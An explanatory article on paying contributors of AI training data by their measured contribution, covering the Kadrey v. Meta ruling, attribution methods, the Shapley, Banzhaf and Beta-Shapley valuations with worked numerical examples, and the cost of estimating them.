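# Paying for AI training data according to its measured contribution

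## What it means to pay for data by its contribution

Contribution-based payment is a proposal that developers, the organisations that train AI models, pay each contributor according to how much their data contributed to the model. A contributor is a person or organisation that supplies training data, such as writing, pictures, code or recordings, or owns the rights in it. Computer scientists have worked on measuring contribution since the late 2010s, and some now want the industry to adopt the measurement as a rule for sharing revenue.

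Hardly anyone gets paid this way today. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals and found six that mentioned any revenue share for the people who made the data. Only one of those six had a public figure, $2,500. The disclosed amounts in the other deals totaled at least $677.3 million.

When AI developers pay for data, they often pay a lump sum for access to an archive, as in OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp, worth roughly $250 million over five years. Such a fee is the same however much the archive improves the model. Paying a flat rate per item has the same weakness, because the developer pays as much for the ten-thousandth photograph of a sunset as for the only photograph of a rare beetle.

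### How a corpus shapes a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, the developer assembles a body of training data, called a corpus, and splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The model predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This repeats billions or trillions of times, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). The order decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

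Each adjustment to the weights starts from where the earlier ones left them, and later ones partly undo it. The whole corpus therefore shapes the weights behind any sentence the trained model writes, and no output comes from one source. The court's own illustration is nearly an exception. If the Golden Gate were the only bridge in an image model's corpus, a request for a bridge would probably yield an orange-red suspension bridge, and anyone could identify the pictures responsible. Nobody could identify them if the corpus also contained fifty thousand other bridges. *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from the licensing organisation Creative Commons, adds that the same information often appears in many places in the corpus, which makes it hard to tell which copy mattered.

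Some data are far more useful than others. One Meta witness said that a model trained only on social media posts would write computer code badly, and the court found books especially valuable because they are long, consistent and mostly well written. To measure a contribution, researchers therefore ask how the model would differ if it had been trained without that contributor's data.

### Four steps from a corpus to a payment

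Paying for data by its contribution starts with a utility function, which measures the quality of a model trained on a given set of data. It might be the share of test questions the model gets right, or the probability the model gives to a particular output. This choice can greatly affect what a contributor is paid, because a poet's collected works may do nothing for a model's score on programming problems but considerably raise the probability it gives to a good sonnet.

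The next step is to measure each contributor's marginal contribution, which is the change in utility when their data is added to a given set of other data. The leave-one-out score is the special case in which that set is everyone else's data. It is computed by training one model on all the data and another without the contributor's data, then subtracting the second model's utility from the first's.

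An example shows why the "given set" matters. Suppose a developer has a basic corpus and adds data from two medical publishers, whose textbooks cover nearly the same material, and from a car-repair forum. The utility is the number of correct answers on a 100-question test about medicine and cars.

| Data added to the basic corpus | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Publisher A | 60 |
| Publisher B | 60 |
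| Forum | 50 |
| Publishers A and B | 62 |
| Publisher A and forum | 70 |
| Publisher B and forum | 70 |
| All three | 72 |

Publisher A's marginal contribution is 20 points if its data is added first and 2 points if publisher B's data is already included. The leave-one-out scores are 2 for each publisher and 10 for the forum, but removing both publishers lowers the model's score by 22 points.

The third step turns scores into shares, most simply by dividing each score by the total. The leave-one-out scores add up to 14, so the forum's share is about 71% and each publisher's is about 14%. The last step divides the pot of money according to these shares. From $1,000, the forum would collect $714 and each publisher $143. If the publishers merged, their joint score would be 22 against the forum's 10, and the merged firm would collect about $688. That is well over twice what the two publishers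 would have received separately for the same textbooks. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles overlap differently, by averaging a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

Contribution scores determine only how to divide the payment. However accurate they are, the total has to come from a contract, a statute or a negotiation.

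### Influence, similarity and retrieval

"Attribution" now refers to several ways of linking an output to a source, most of which do not measure the effect of training data. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for training documents that influenced the model to produce an output, from corroborative attribution, which looks for documents that support what the output says. In the paper's running example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page can corroborate that figure even if it was never in the training data. Conversely, methods for estimating training influence sometimes flag documents on subjects unrelated to the output.

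Similarity is the easiest link to compute. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the multi-trillion-token training corpus of the OLMo models and shows, within about 4.5 seconds, passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without it, and a stock phrase may match thousands of pages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal representation of them resembles that of the output, but it states explicitly that this is not a finding of training influence.

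*GUDA* (2026) offers some evidence of how far similarity differs from contribution. For image generators, it compared similarity scores from CLIP, a model that turns images into comparable lists of numbers, with methods that estimate the effect of removing a whole group of training images. The similarity scores could be competitive at ranking the groups but were typically worse at identifying the single most important one. A scheme that pays most of the money to the top-ranked group could therefore pay the wrong group if it relied on similarity.

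*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that a similarity score equals, up to a constant, the exact influence of an example under a specially constructed one-step update to the model. But the developer did not train the model with that update. Anyone who reports "influence" therefore has to say which counterfactual they mean, because deleting the data and retraining is a different experiment from updating a finished model once.

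Retrieval happens after training. When a question arrives, many chatbots search the web or a user's files and add what they find to the model's input. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) treats this input as a separate way that data shape a model's behaviour, alongside the training data that determine the weights. Giving credit is easier with retrieval because the system has a record of what it fetched. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, splits fetched material into numbered chunks and cites the ones that support a claim.

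A retrieved document may make no difference to the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests for this by withholding one document at a time and sampling four new answers. A document that only supports what the model would have said anyway counts as having no influence. A fee for each retrieved article may be sensible, but it pays for use at the moment of answering and does not pay contributors for their data in the training corpus.

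### What data did, what it costs and what the developer owes

Even if a contribution score measured exactly how much an archive had improved a model, the developer would still not know what price would persuade the owner to supply it. A hobbyist may post an excellent tutorial for free, while a clinic may want a large sum before it cleans and releases records that help only slightly. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* models data owners with private costs of sharing, and shows that valuing data by leave-one-out scores or the Shapley value does not lead them to report those costs truthfully. The paper turns to payment rules from auction theory instead.

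Paying by contribution also differs from paying what the law requires. In the United States much depends on fair use, the copyright defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and the most important consideration in fair use is harm to the market for the original work. A reference book could greatly improve a model without its author losing a sale. Conversely, a model could gain almost nothing from each of a thousand interchangeable romance novels, yet produce output that undercuts them all.

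In *Kadrey*, the court held that authors have no legal claim to the market for licensing their books as training data, so lost licence fees did not count as harm. It thought that competition from large numbers of machine-written books could count, but it ruled for Meta because these plaintiffs had brought no meaningful evidence of it. Another judge of the same court had rejected that argument two days earlier, so the question is far from settled.

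Contribution still matters indirectly. The *Kadrey* court said that the proper comparison is with a world where developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books. This resembles a leave-one-out comparison, but it removes all copyrighted books at once and counts lost sales instead of test scores.

Fairness involves more than law and price. Some people think reward should follow effort, and some authors care more about being named than being paid. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence may satisfy some financial claims without fine-grained tracing, but that a writer building a reputation needs to be credited.

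### From "data as labor" to revenue sharing

The idea of paying people for their data is older than the methods for measuring what that data contributes. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and E. Glen Weyl, an economist, championed "data as labor" in the 2010s. In 2018, they argued with Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and others that companies should stop treating data as a free by-product of using a website and treat it as something people produce. Their argument gave a reason to pay people but no worked-out formula for how much each person should get.

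In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's *Data Shapley* applied the Shapley value to individual training examples to measure their contribution. Ruoxi Jia and colleagues published faster ways to compute such values the same year. Researchers have since used these values to find mislabelled examples and to discuss prices.

Chatbots then began to earn revenue that could be shared with data providers. *Should ChatGPT and Bard Share Revenue with Their Data Providers?* (2023) cited Getty Images and Google's AdSense as precedents and proposed a scoring system that drew on text similarity, so it would have paid at least partly for resemblance. The *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) considered artists whose styles mix in a generated picture.

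The most complete call to action so far is Zhang's *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It argues that developers should pay data providers in proportion to their measurable impact on outputs, that the payments should grow with subscription and advertising income, and that outsiders should be able to audit the payments. In Zhang's example, a provider with 20% influence on an output that earns $10 receives $2.

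The arithmetic is trivial once the 20% is known, but much is still missing before anyone can know it. Zhang calls for influence estimates that take less compute, methods that cover fine-tuning and the other stages after pretraining, and auditable contracts to handle the payments.

### The case for the proposal and the doubts about it

One argument for paying by results is that nobody can price data accurately in advance. The *Shapley Values-Powered Framework* observes that, at training time, the developer does not know which data will later be in demand, and that 1% of the data might account for everything the model generates. The abstract of Zhang's paper, which ICML lists as *Position: Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems*, argues that one-time and blanket licences fail to align the incentives of developers and creators. Jia and colleagues note that a contributor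 who has sold data for a lump sum has no further financial stake in keeping the data good or the consent records in order.

The other main argument concerns supply. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* models a market of developers and human annotators in which low pay drives out the better sellers, making both the data and the AI models trained on it worse. In this market, pricing data by its measured value keeps those sellers from leaving. Jia and colleagues expect a similar effect across the whole data economy, and think that estimates of usefulness would also help developers find good data from small suppliers they now overlook. They propose this as a framework and have not tested it in a pilot.

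One objection to paying by contribution is that most payments would be very small. Meta (2025) argued in a reply brief in *Kadrey* that any individual book contributes negligibly to a model's performance, too little for a market in training licences to form. The newsletter essay *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value to AI?* (2024) is sympathetic to creators but accepts that the average person's leave-one-out score is probably close to zero. It also warns that a clumsy scheme could widen inequality by paying most people fifty cents and a few a windfall. It argues, however, that creators need not bargain individually.

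The *Kadrey* record gives some support to that reply. A Meta employee had called books the best resource the company could think of, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Books could be that valuable together even if a single book were worth almost nothing. The two medical publishers were in the same position, with 2 points each and 22 together. Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as one contributor before measuring starts, and that decision can affect payments more than the choice of method.

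Paying for data by its contribution also requires identifying whom to pay. *AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing revenue among several kinds of contributor, warns that layered permissions and varied licence terms make it impossible to link a measured value directly to a rights holder. Meta had a similar problem when it tried to license books, because individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights for AI training. Wührl and colleagues call attribution largely unsolved even as a technical problem, and note that it requires disclosure of training data, which commercial services do not currently provide.

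Jia and colleagues support paying for data by its contribution, but raise two worries about it. Contributors may optimise for the metric that determines their pay at the expense of the data's real quality, and prices may collapse where many people can supply much the same data. They suggest that contributors could resist this collapse by forming unions around particular tasks, but concede that the risk remains for truly commoditised data.

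## The Shapley value and the fairness rules behind it

The Shapley value is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how cooperating players should divide their winnings. In the example of the two medical publishers, each publisher adds 20 correct answers in the half of the orders where it joins before the other, and 2 in the half where it joins after. Each publisher's Shapley value is the average, 11. The car-repair forum always adds 10, so its value is 10. The three values add up to 32, the whole improvement from 40 correct answers to 72.

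Each publisher would now collect about $344 of the same $1,000, and the forum about $313. Merging would no longer help the publishers, because their joint value would be 22, the sum of their separate values.

### The formula

For n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other contributors. |S| is the number of contributors in S, and U is the utility function, which is zero when nobody has joined. U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction before it is the share of all n! joining orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i.

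Both 2019 papers that applied this formula to training data were written with payment in mind. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit part of their medical records, analysts would pay to train a model on them, and the market needed a rule for dividing the money among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, an early version of their *Data Shapley* paper, posed much the same problem with a model trained on the histories of 1,000 patients to predict heart disease.

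Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the utility of every possible set of contributors. Twenty contributors can form more than a million sets, so in practice researchers estimate the value.

### Two identical datasets and a third

Suppose contributors A and B hold identical data. Either copy alone gives the model a utility of 60, and the second copy adds nothing. C holds different data, which always add 30. The utility with everyone's data is 90, and the developer has $90 to share. The three contributors can join in six orders, and each row below shows what each contributor adds in one of them.

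| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 30, because A's and B's copies can replace each other. If the developer pays each contributor its score in dollars, it keeps $60 that it would not have earned without A's and B's data. If it divides the pot in proportion to the scores, C gets all $90. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed paying royalties by Shapley value partly because different copyright owners often hold duplicates of the same material.

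### The four axioms as rules for pay

The case for averaging over joining orders rests on a theorem of Shapley's. He set out four rules, or axioms, that a fair division should obey and proved that only this average obeys all four.

Efficiency requires the values to add up to the utility of the model trained on everyone's data. For pay, this means the payments distribute all the money available, with no shortfall and nothing left over for the developer. Jia, Dao and colleagues call this requirement group rationality, because a rational group expects to share out everything it earned together.

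Under the symmetry rule, two contributors receive the same pay if they would add the same amount to every possible set of the other contributors. Their reputations, the quality of their lawyers and the cost of producing their data make no difference.

Under the null player axiom, a contributor receives nothing if adding their data never changes the utility of any set of contributors. A novelist whose books don't affect anything the utility function measures would be paid nothing, even if the books took ten years to write.

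Linearity matters when a developer has more than one source of revenue, such as a coding assistant and a medical assistant built on the same model. The developer could calculate each contributor's pay separately for each product, or add the two utility functions together and calculate it once. Linearity guarantees that the contributor gets the same total either way. Ghorbani and Zou apply the axiom to single test questions. A model's accuracy is a sum over questions, so a contributor's value should be the sum of its values for each question.

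### Why only one rule obeys all four

The proof starts with a simple utility function, which is 1 if all the members of any given group of contributors take part and 0 otherwise. Contributors outside the group never change the utility, so they get nothing by the null player axiom. The members of the group are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same amount. By efficiency, the total is 1, so each member of a group of four must get one quarter.

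Every other utility function is a sum of such all-or-nothing pieces, each multiplied by a positive or negative number, and there is only one way to break it down. The example of A, B and C has four pieces: 60 for A's presence, 60 for B's, 30 for C's, and minus 60 when A and B are both present, to correct for counting the same data twice. A gets its own 60 minus half of the deduction, which leaves 30. B also gets 30 by the same calculation, and C gets its own 30. Linearity means that each contributor's total must be the sum of its shares of the pieces, so any two rules that satisfy all four axioms give the same result. The average over joining orders satisfies all four, so it is the only rule that does.

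This result requires efficiency, because a family of other rules also meets the remaining three conditions. Ghorbani and Zou left efficiency off their list and stated too strongly that those three conditions fix the formula up to a constant multiplier.

### Banzhaf and Beta-Shapley

A semivalue is a weighted average of a contributor's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set the contributor joins. The Shapley value and the leave-one-out score are both semivalues. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, while the leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the largest set.

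The Banzhaf value, which comes from a 1964 work by John Banzhaf, gives every set the same weight, whatever its size:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

In the example, A can join nobody, B, C, or B and C together, adding 60, 0, 60 and 0 respectively. These average 30, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values agree. They differ if the data are complementary. Suppose three datasets are worth 90 together but useless unless the developer has all of them. Each contributor adds something in only one case out of four, when the other two are already there. The Banzhaf value is one quarter of 90 for each, or 22.5, which leaves a quarter of the total unpaid. The Shapley value is one third of 90 for each, or 30, because each contributor comes last in a third of the orders.

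Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, introduced a version with two adjustable settings, written Beta(α, β). Beta(1, 1) is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α shifts the weight towards small sets, and raising β shifts it towards large ones, so that Beta(1, β) approaches the leave-one-out score as β grows. Applied to both examples, with a pot of 90 each time, the rules give these values:

| Rule | A and B, each | C | Total | All-or-nothing data, each | Total |
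|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 12 | 30 | 54 | 60 | 180 |
| Shapley | 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Banzhaf | 30 | 30 | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 48 | 30 | 126 | 6 | 18 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the pot in both cases. Researchers who dropped the efficiency rule mostly had uses other than payment in mind. Kwon and Zou point out that finding mislabelled examples requires only the ranking of the values, which stays the same if they are all doubled.

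In return, the alternatives are less sensitive to noise. Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data usually end up with slightly different scores. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They valued the photographs five times, changing only the random seed, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. If people had been paid for those photographs by Shapley value, who earned more would have depended mostly on the random seed.

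Wang and Jia also prove that no semivalue tolerates more noise than the Banzhaf value. They measure tolerance by the safety margin, the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the ranking of two contributors whom the true utilities clearly separate. With 20 contributors, their formulas give the Banzhaf value a margin 512 times that of leave-one-out, while the Shapley value's margin is about 13 times that of leave-one-out. The Banzhaf value tolerates more noise because errors do the most damage on heavily weighted sets, and it weights all sets equally.

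However, a stable ranking isn't always more accurate. When Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often to use each example in training, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 datasets. But it was the best at detecting mislabelled examples on only 6.

Beta-Shapley instead deals with noise by changing how much each set size counts. Kwon and Zou show that the larger the set an example joins, the harder its effect is to distinguish from noise. In their tests with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, the contributions of good and bad examples became indistinguishable once the set had more than about 150 members. They therefore favour settings such as Beta(4, 1), which rely mainly on small sets.

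How much the instability of the Shapley value matters for pay depends largely on how much data each contributor holds. These experiments found the instability in the values of single photographs. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect training noise to matter very little when each contributor holds a whole data source, though they concede the royalty for a very small source could be noisy. So there is little reason to give up the efficiency rule when the contributors are a few large publishers. If they are a million individual users, their ranking by Shapley value might be mostly chance.

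A developer could rescale the Banzhaf values until they add up to the pot. In the all-or-nothing case, each contributor would again get a third of the pot. But Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every utility function must be identical. The rescaled Banzhaf value always has the same total as the Shapley value but can divide it differently, so it isn't a semivalue. Rescaling breaks linearity, which means that separate payments for two products may not add up to a single payment for both.

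### Copies and originals

How A and B came to hold identical data does not affect the calculation. Whether they photographed the same street on the same day or B copied A's archive, the utilities are the same, so symmetry requires equal pay. If B copied the archive, B collects 30, and A earns 30 instead of the 60 it would have earned without B.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) respond in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* by changing which joining orders count. Their method uses a chart of who derived data from whom and averages only over orders in which each source comes before its copies. If B copied A, three orders remain (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B). In all of them A adds 60, B adds nothing and C adds 30, so these amounts become their payments. The developer can also give each contributor a weight, for example because of legal risk or doubtful origins. A contributor with a heavier weight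 is likely to join later, when other data may already provide the same information.

The experiments used images, including handwritten digits, from eight providers with 100 examples each. One provider supplied originals, another supplied altered versions of them, and four sold images from generative models. The seventh copied from the originals and the altered versions, and the eighth did the same but changed labels at random. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copyist too much credit. Restricting the orders in which providers are added moved credit back to the upstream sources and could make the copyist's value negative.

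This works well when the original and derived data are substitutes, but it can give unfair results when each needs the other. Suppose hospital A supplies unlabelled X-rays, B supplies the diagnoses for them, and neither is any use alone. Because B's work derives from A's, A must always join first, when its data adds nothing. B then joins and gets all the credit, so the hospital is paid nothing for its X-rays, which few people would think fair. This result follows from the method's axioms. When a group's data is useful only if every member contributes, the axioms allow credit only for members with no descendants in that group.

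The method also requires knowing who copied whom. Lee and colleagues say the values should differ greatly depending on whether i copied j, j copied i, or both made the same discovery independently. They also used census data, with table columns in place of data owners, to test how much errors in the chart matter. Most changes to a single link shifted the values by less than 5%, but changes to a few links had much larger effects. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, note that the method cannot check whether contributors reported the chart honestly, and they propose treating close copies as a single unit when nobody can trust the claims about origin.

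*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) extends the idea to circular priorities, and *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) applies restricted orders to production chains that combine raw data, derived data and data services.

### What the utility function counts

The axioms apply only after someone has chosen a utility function. Suppose the developer's revenue grows with the square of the model's score, and we rescale the utility so that the total is still 90. The utility is then 40 for A's or B's data alone, 10 for C's alone, 40 for A and B together, and 90 for C with either of them. Every set keeps its rank, so a developer choosing between models would make the same decisions as before. But A and B now get about 26.7 each, and C gets 36.7, which is 22% more than before for the same data.

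Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measured how much such choices matter on real datasets. They varied one choice at a time, such as how heavily to weigh false alarms against missed cases, or whether to score errors by their mean square or its square root. Some sets of examples are too small to train a sensible model, so the analyst has to pick a size below which a set counts as untrained. This easily overlooked choice had the largest reported effect. On a credit dataset, moving the threshold between zero and a tenth of the data could change the median person's payout by about five times the average payout, and some people's by up to fifteen times.

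One widely used software package ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default. An analyst who keeps that default is making a decision about pay, probably without knowing it.

Diehl and Wilson conclude that the axioms make a division fair only if the people affected have agreed on the utility function. Several functions may be defensible, so a developer acting in bad faith could try them and keep the one that favours its friends, and even a developer acting in good faith has no principle for choosing among them.

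Shapley values depend on the test data as well as the scoring. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test data but not to the training data. With a simple classifier that labels each case by its five nearest training examples, the Shapley values shrank towards zero and fewer training examples had a positive value. The noise changes which training examples are nearest to a test case, and so which of them earn credit. The paper proposes a correction that largely restores the original pattern, but it needs the noise-free results as a reference.

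### Who else takes part

A contributor's pay also depends on everyone else's data. If B withdraws, A's pay doubles from 30 to 60. If instead a fourth contributor adds another copy, A's pay falls to 20, and with k identical copies each holder gets 60/k. A cannot prevent this fall, which is one way the price of commoditised data could collapse.

Ghorbani and Zou regard this dependence as reasonable and even desirable, since data are less useful when the developer already has something similar. It is harder to defend to a contributor whose income halves although neither their work nor the model's quality has changed. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) offers a partial remedy by averaging a contributor's Shapley value over many datasets that could have come from the same source, instead of using only the one the developer happened to collect. Averaging should make pay steadier,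 but the averages need not add up to the utility of the model the developer actually trained, so this method may again sacrifice efficiency.

### Negative values

Data that make a model worse can have a negative Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 health centres in UK Biobank, a large collection of British health records, for predicting colon cancer. The Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou hypothesize that this was because its patients were unusual. Older people in the full dataset were more likely to develop the disease, but in Nottingham there was no significant age difference between people who developed it and people who did not. Nothing suggests that the centre did anything wrong, but it would owe money if payments strictly followed the formula.

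Wang, Deng and colleagues encountered the same problem with text. Their utility function is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a particular output. When the output was a medical abstract, the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value, probably because so much of that text is in other languages. They count negative values as zero and divide the money among the rest.

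No contributor would sign a contract that could leave them in debt, so some rule against negative payments is probably unavoidable. But such a rule breaks linearity, because pay then depends on how the developer groups its outputs. Suppose a contributor's value is +10 on medical questions and −10 on legal ones. If the developer calculates pay separately for each subject, the contributor is paid for the +10 and loses nothing for the −10. If it calculates pay once for all questions together, the two values cancel and the contributor gets nothing.

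### Models that nobody would train

The Shapley value gives sets of every size the same total weight. With 1,000 contributors, a tenth of the weight falls on sets of fewer than 100, where marginal contributions tend to be largest. This may be harmless for a simple classifier, since 50 examples can be enough to train a useful one. But a language model trained on a handful of websites would produce gibberish, so the improvement from adding one more website is a very poor measure of what that website contributes to the finished model.

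Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) discuss this difficulty in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, which is mainly about valuing whole groups of data. Filling in random or zero utilities for small sets could badly distort the results. They propose a size threshold, below which a set gets the baseline utility of a model trained on pure noise. That is sensible for a language model, but the same kind of threshold moved payouts a lot in the credit data.

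The Banzhaf value largely avoids the problem, because most possible sets contain about half of the contributors. Beta-Shapley with a high α makes it worse, because it gives more weight to small sets. Kwon and Zou get the clearest signal from these sets, but they are the least meaningful ones for a large model.

Another solution is to start from a model that already works. Wang, Deng and colleagues first trained a small language model on general web text, then trained it further on different combinations of five sources, including Wikipedia and medical papers. Even the model for the smallest set could therefore write, and every comparison was between models that somebody might use. However, the people who wrote the general web text receive nothing under this method. Their work also reduces what the five paid sources can add, so deciding which data belongs to the base corpus and which is paid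 for can matter as much as the formula.

### Why Shapley pay is a poor guide to which data to buy

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that even if contributors' pay reflects their value, a developer that renews its contracts with the highest earners and drops the rest may do no better than if it had chosen at random.

Without further knowledge of the utility function, no test based only on Shapley values can beat a coin toss at deciding which of two sets of training data gives the better model, if tests are scored on their worst cases. The score is a test's worst-case success rate when the first set is at least as good, plus its worst-case success rate when the second is better. A coin toss scores 1. The same limit has been proved for the Banzhaf value.

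The reason is that the Shapley values leave out most of the information in the utility function. Three contributors form seven possible sets, each with its own utility, but there are only three Shapley values, so many different utility functions lead to the same pay. In the A, B and C example, which is a scaled version of theirs, A and B hold copies of the same data and everyone gets 30. Everyone would also get 30 if all three held different data worth 30 each. In the first case, the developer would lose nothing by dropping B but would lose 30 by dropping C. In the second, the developer would lose 30 by dropping either. Nobody could tell from the payments which case they were in.

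In practice, selecting training data by Shapley value has had mixed results. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared models trained on examples selected this way with models trained on 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, the selected examples did about as well as the average random subset. When many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best random subset. Shapley values are good at separating sound data from bad data because bad data tend to contribute less to any set they join. They are also reliable when each contributor has a fixed score and the utility depends only on the sum of those scores. A and B do not meet this condition because their data are identical.

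The theorem gives reason to doubt that payments could also act as prices, which developers would use to decide what data to look for and contributors would use to decide what to produce. A developer that pays A, B and C $30 each could drop C to save $30, keep two copies of the same archive, and lose a third of its model's utility. To avoid this, it would need to know the utilities of the different combinations. A developer that computed the Shapley values by retraining already has many of these, but a contributor who sees only the payments does not. The theorem does not show that $30 each is an unfair division of what the model has already earned.

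## Estimating contribution when retraining is too expensive

An exact Shapley calculation by retraining requires a model for every possible set of contributors, including the empty set, which comes to 1,048,576 models for 20 contributors. If each model took an hour to train, one computer would need about 120 years, and every further contributor would double that. Leave-one-out scores need only one extra model per contributor, but a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run won't repeat it 20 times to calculate royalties.

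Some methods of estimating contribution save money by training fewer models, while others mainly use the gradients of a model the developer is training anyway.

### Sampling joining orders

Permutation sampling, the standard way to estimate Shapley values by retraining, uses a random sample of the joining orders instead of all of them. The developer shuffles the contributors, trains a model on the first contributor's data, then another on the first two contributors' data, and so on until everyone has joined. Each contributor gets credit for the rise in utility when its data is added. The developer repeats this with many shuffles and averages each contributor's credits.

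In the example where A and B hold identical data worth 60 and C's data always add 30, two shuffles that both put A before B would give estimates of 60 for A and 0 for B, although both should be 30. More shuffles would correct this. The three estimates always add up to 90, whatever the order, because each shuffle divides the whole utility among the contributors. The total paid can therefore match the money available exactly even when the individual shares are badly wrong.

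*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a simple bound on the number of shuffles, m, that is enough for one contributor:

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Here r is the range of the contributor's marginal contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the marginal contributions lie between 0 and 20 points on a test, and the developer wants an estimate within 1 point with 95% probability, 738 shuffles are enough. With 20 contributors, that means at most 14,760 models, or about 1.4% of the full number. Halving the error takes four times as many shuffles.

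Estimating every contributor's value accurately at once requires training more models. Jia, Dao and colleagues show that the number grows roughly as N² log N for N contributors. They reduce this to N(log N)² by borrowing from group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples so that it can run fewer tests. Their algorithm trains models on the data of random sets of contributors. Each model helps to compare every contributor in the set with every contributor outside it. The algorithm uses these comparisons to estimate the differences between contributors' values, then finds values that fit those differences and add up to the total. For a million contributors, the formula still gives about 190 million models, ignoring constants.

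Ghorbani and Zou save time by ending each shuffle early. The more data a model already has, the less the next contributor usually adds, so their algorithm stops training once the utility is within a chosen tolerance of the full model's. Contributors whose data hasn't yet been added get zero credit for that shuffle. In the example of the two medical publishers and the car-repair forum, a tolerance of 3 points would end a shuffle once one publisher and the forum had joined, because the model would already get 70 answers right, compared with 72 for the full model. The other publisher would get 0 instead of 2 for that shuffle. Averaged over all the orders, each publisher's value would fall from 11 to about 10.3, and a little of the pot would be left unpaid.

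### Nearest neighbours and data grouped by owner

Calculating exact Shapley values takes little computation for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by its most similar training examples and so have no weights to train. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) proves that the exact values of all N examples can be calculated in about N log N steps, roughly as many as it takes to sort the examples by their distance from the test case. In experiments with up to 10 million examples, the exact calculation was up to a thousand times faster than the baseline approximation. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, replaced the utility function with one that better reflects the classifier's performance. The new version was better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets.

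A language model's developer could use such a classifier only as a stand-in for the language model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that a stand-in measures the data's contribution to a different learning process. A document could be much more useful to a classifier that looks for similar documents than to a model that has to write new ones.

Grouping data by owner works for any model, because the number of sets depends only on the number of contributors. Twenty publishers form 1,048,576 sets, even if each has a million articles. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for developers who also need values for single examples. It treats each example in one group as a player and each of the other groups as one player. With 100 examples in ten groups of ten, there are 19 players at a time, which means 524,288 sets for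 each group instead of about 10³⁰ sets in total. The results only approximate the Shapley values of the 100 examples.

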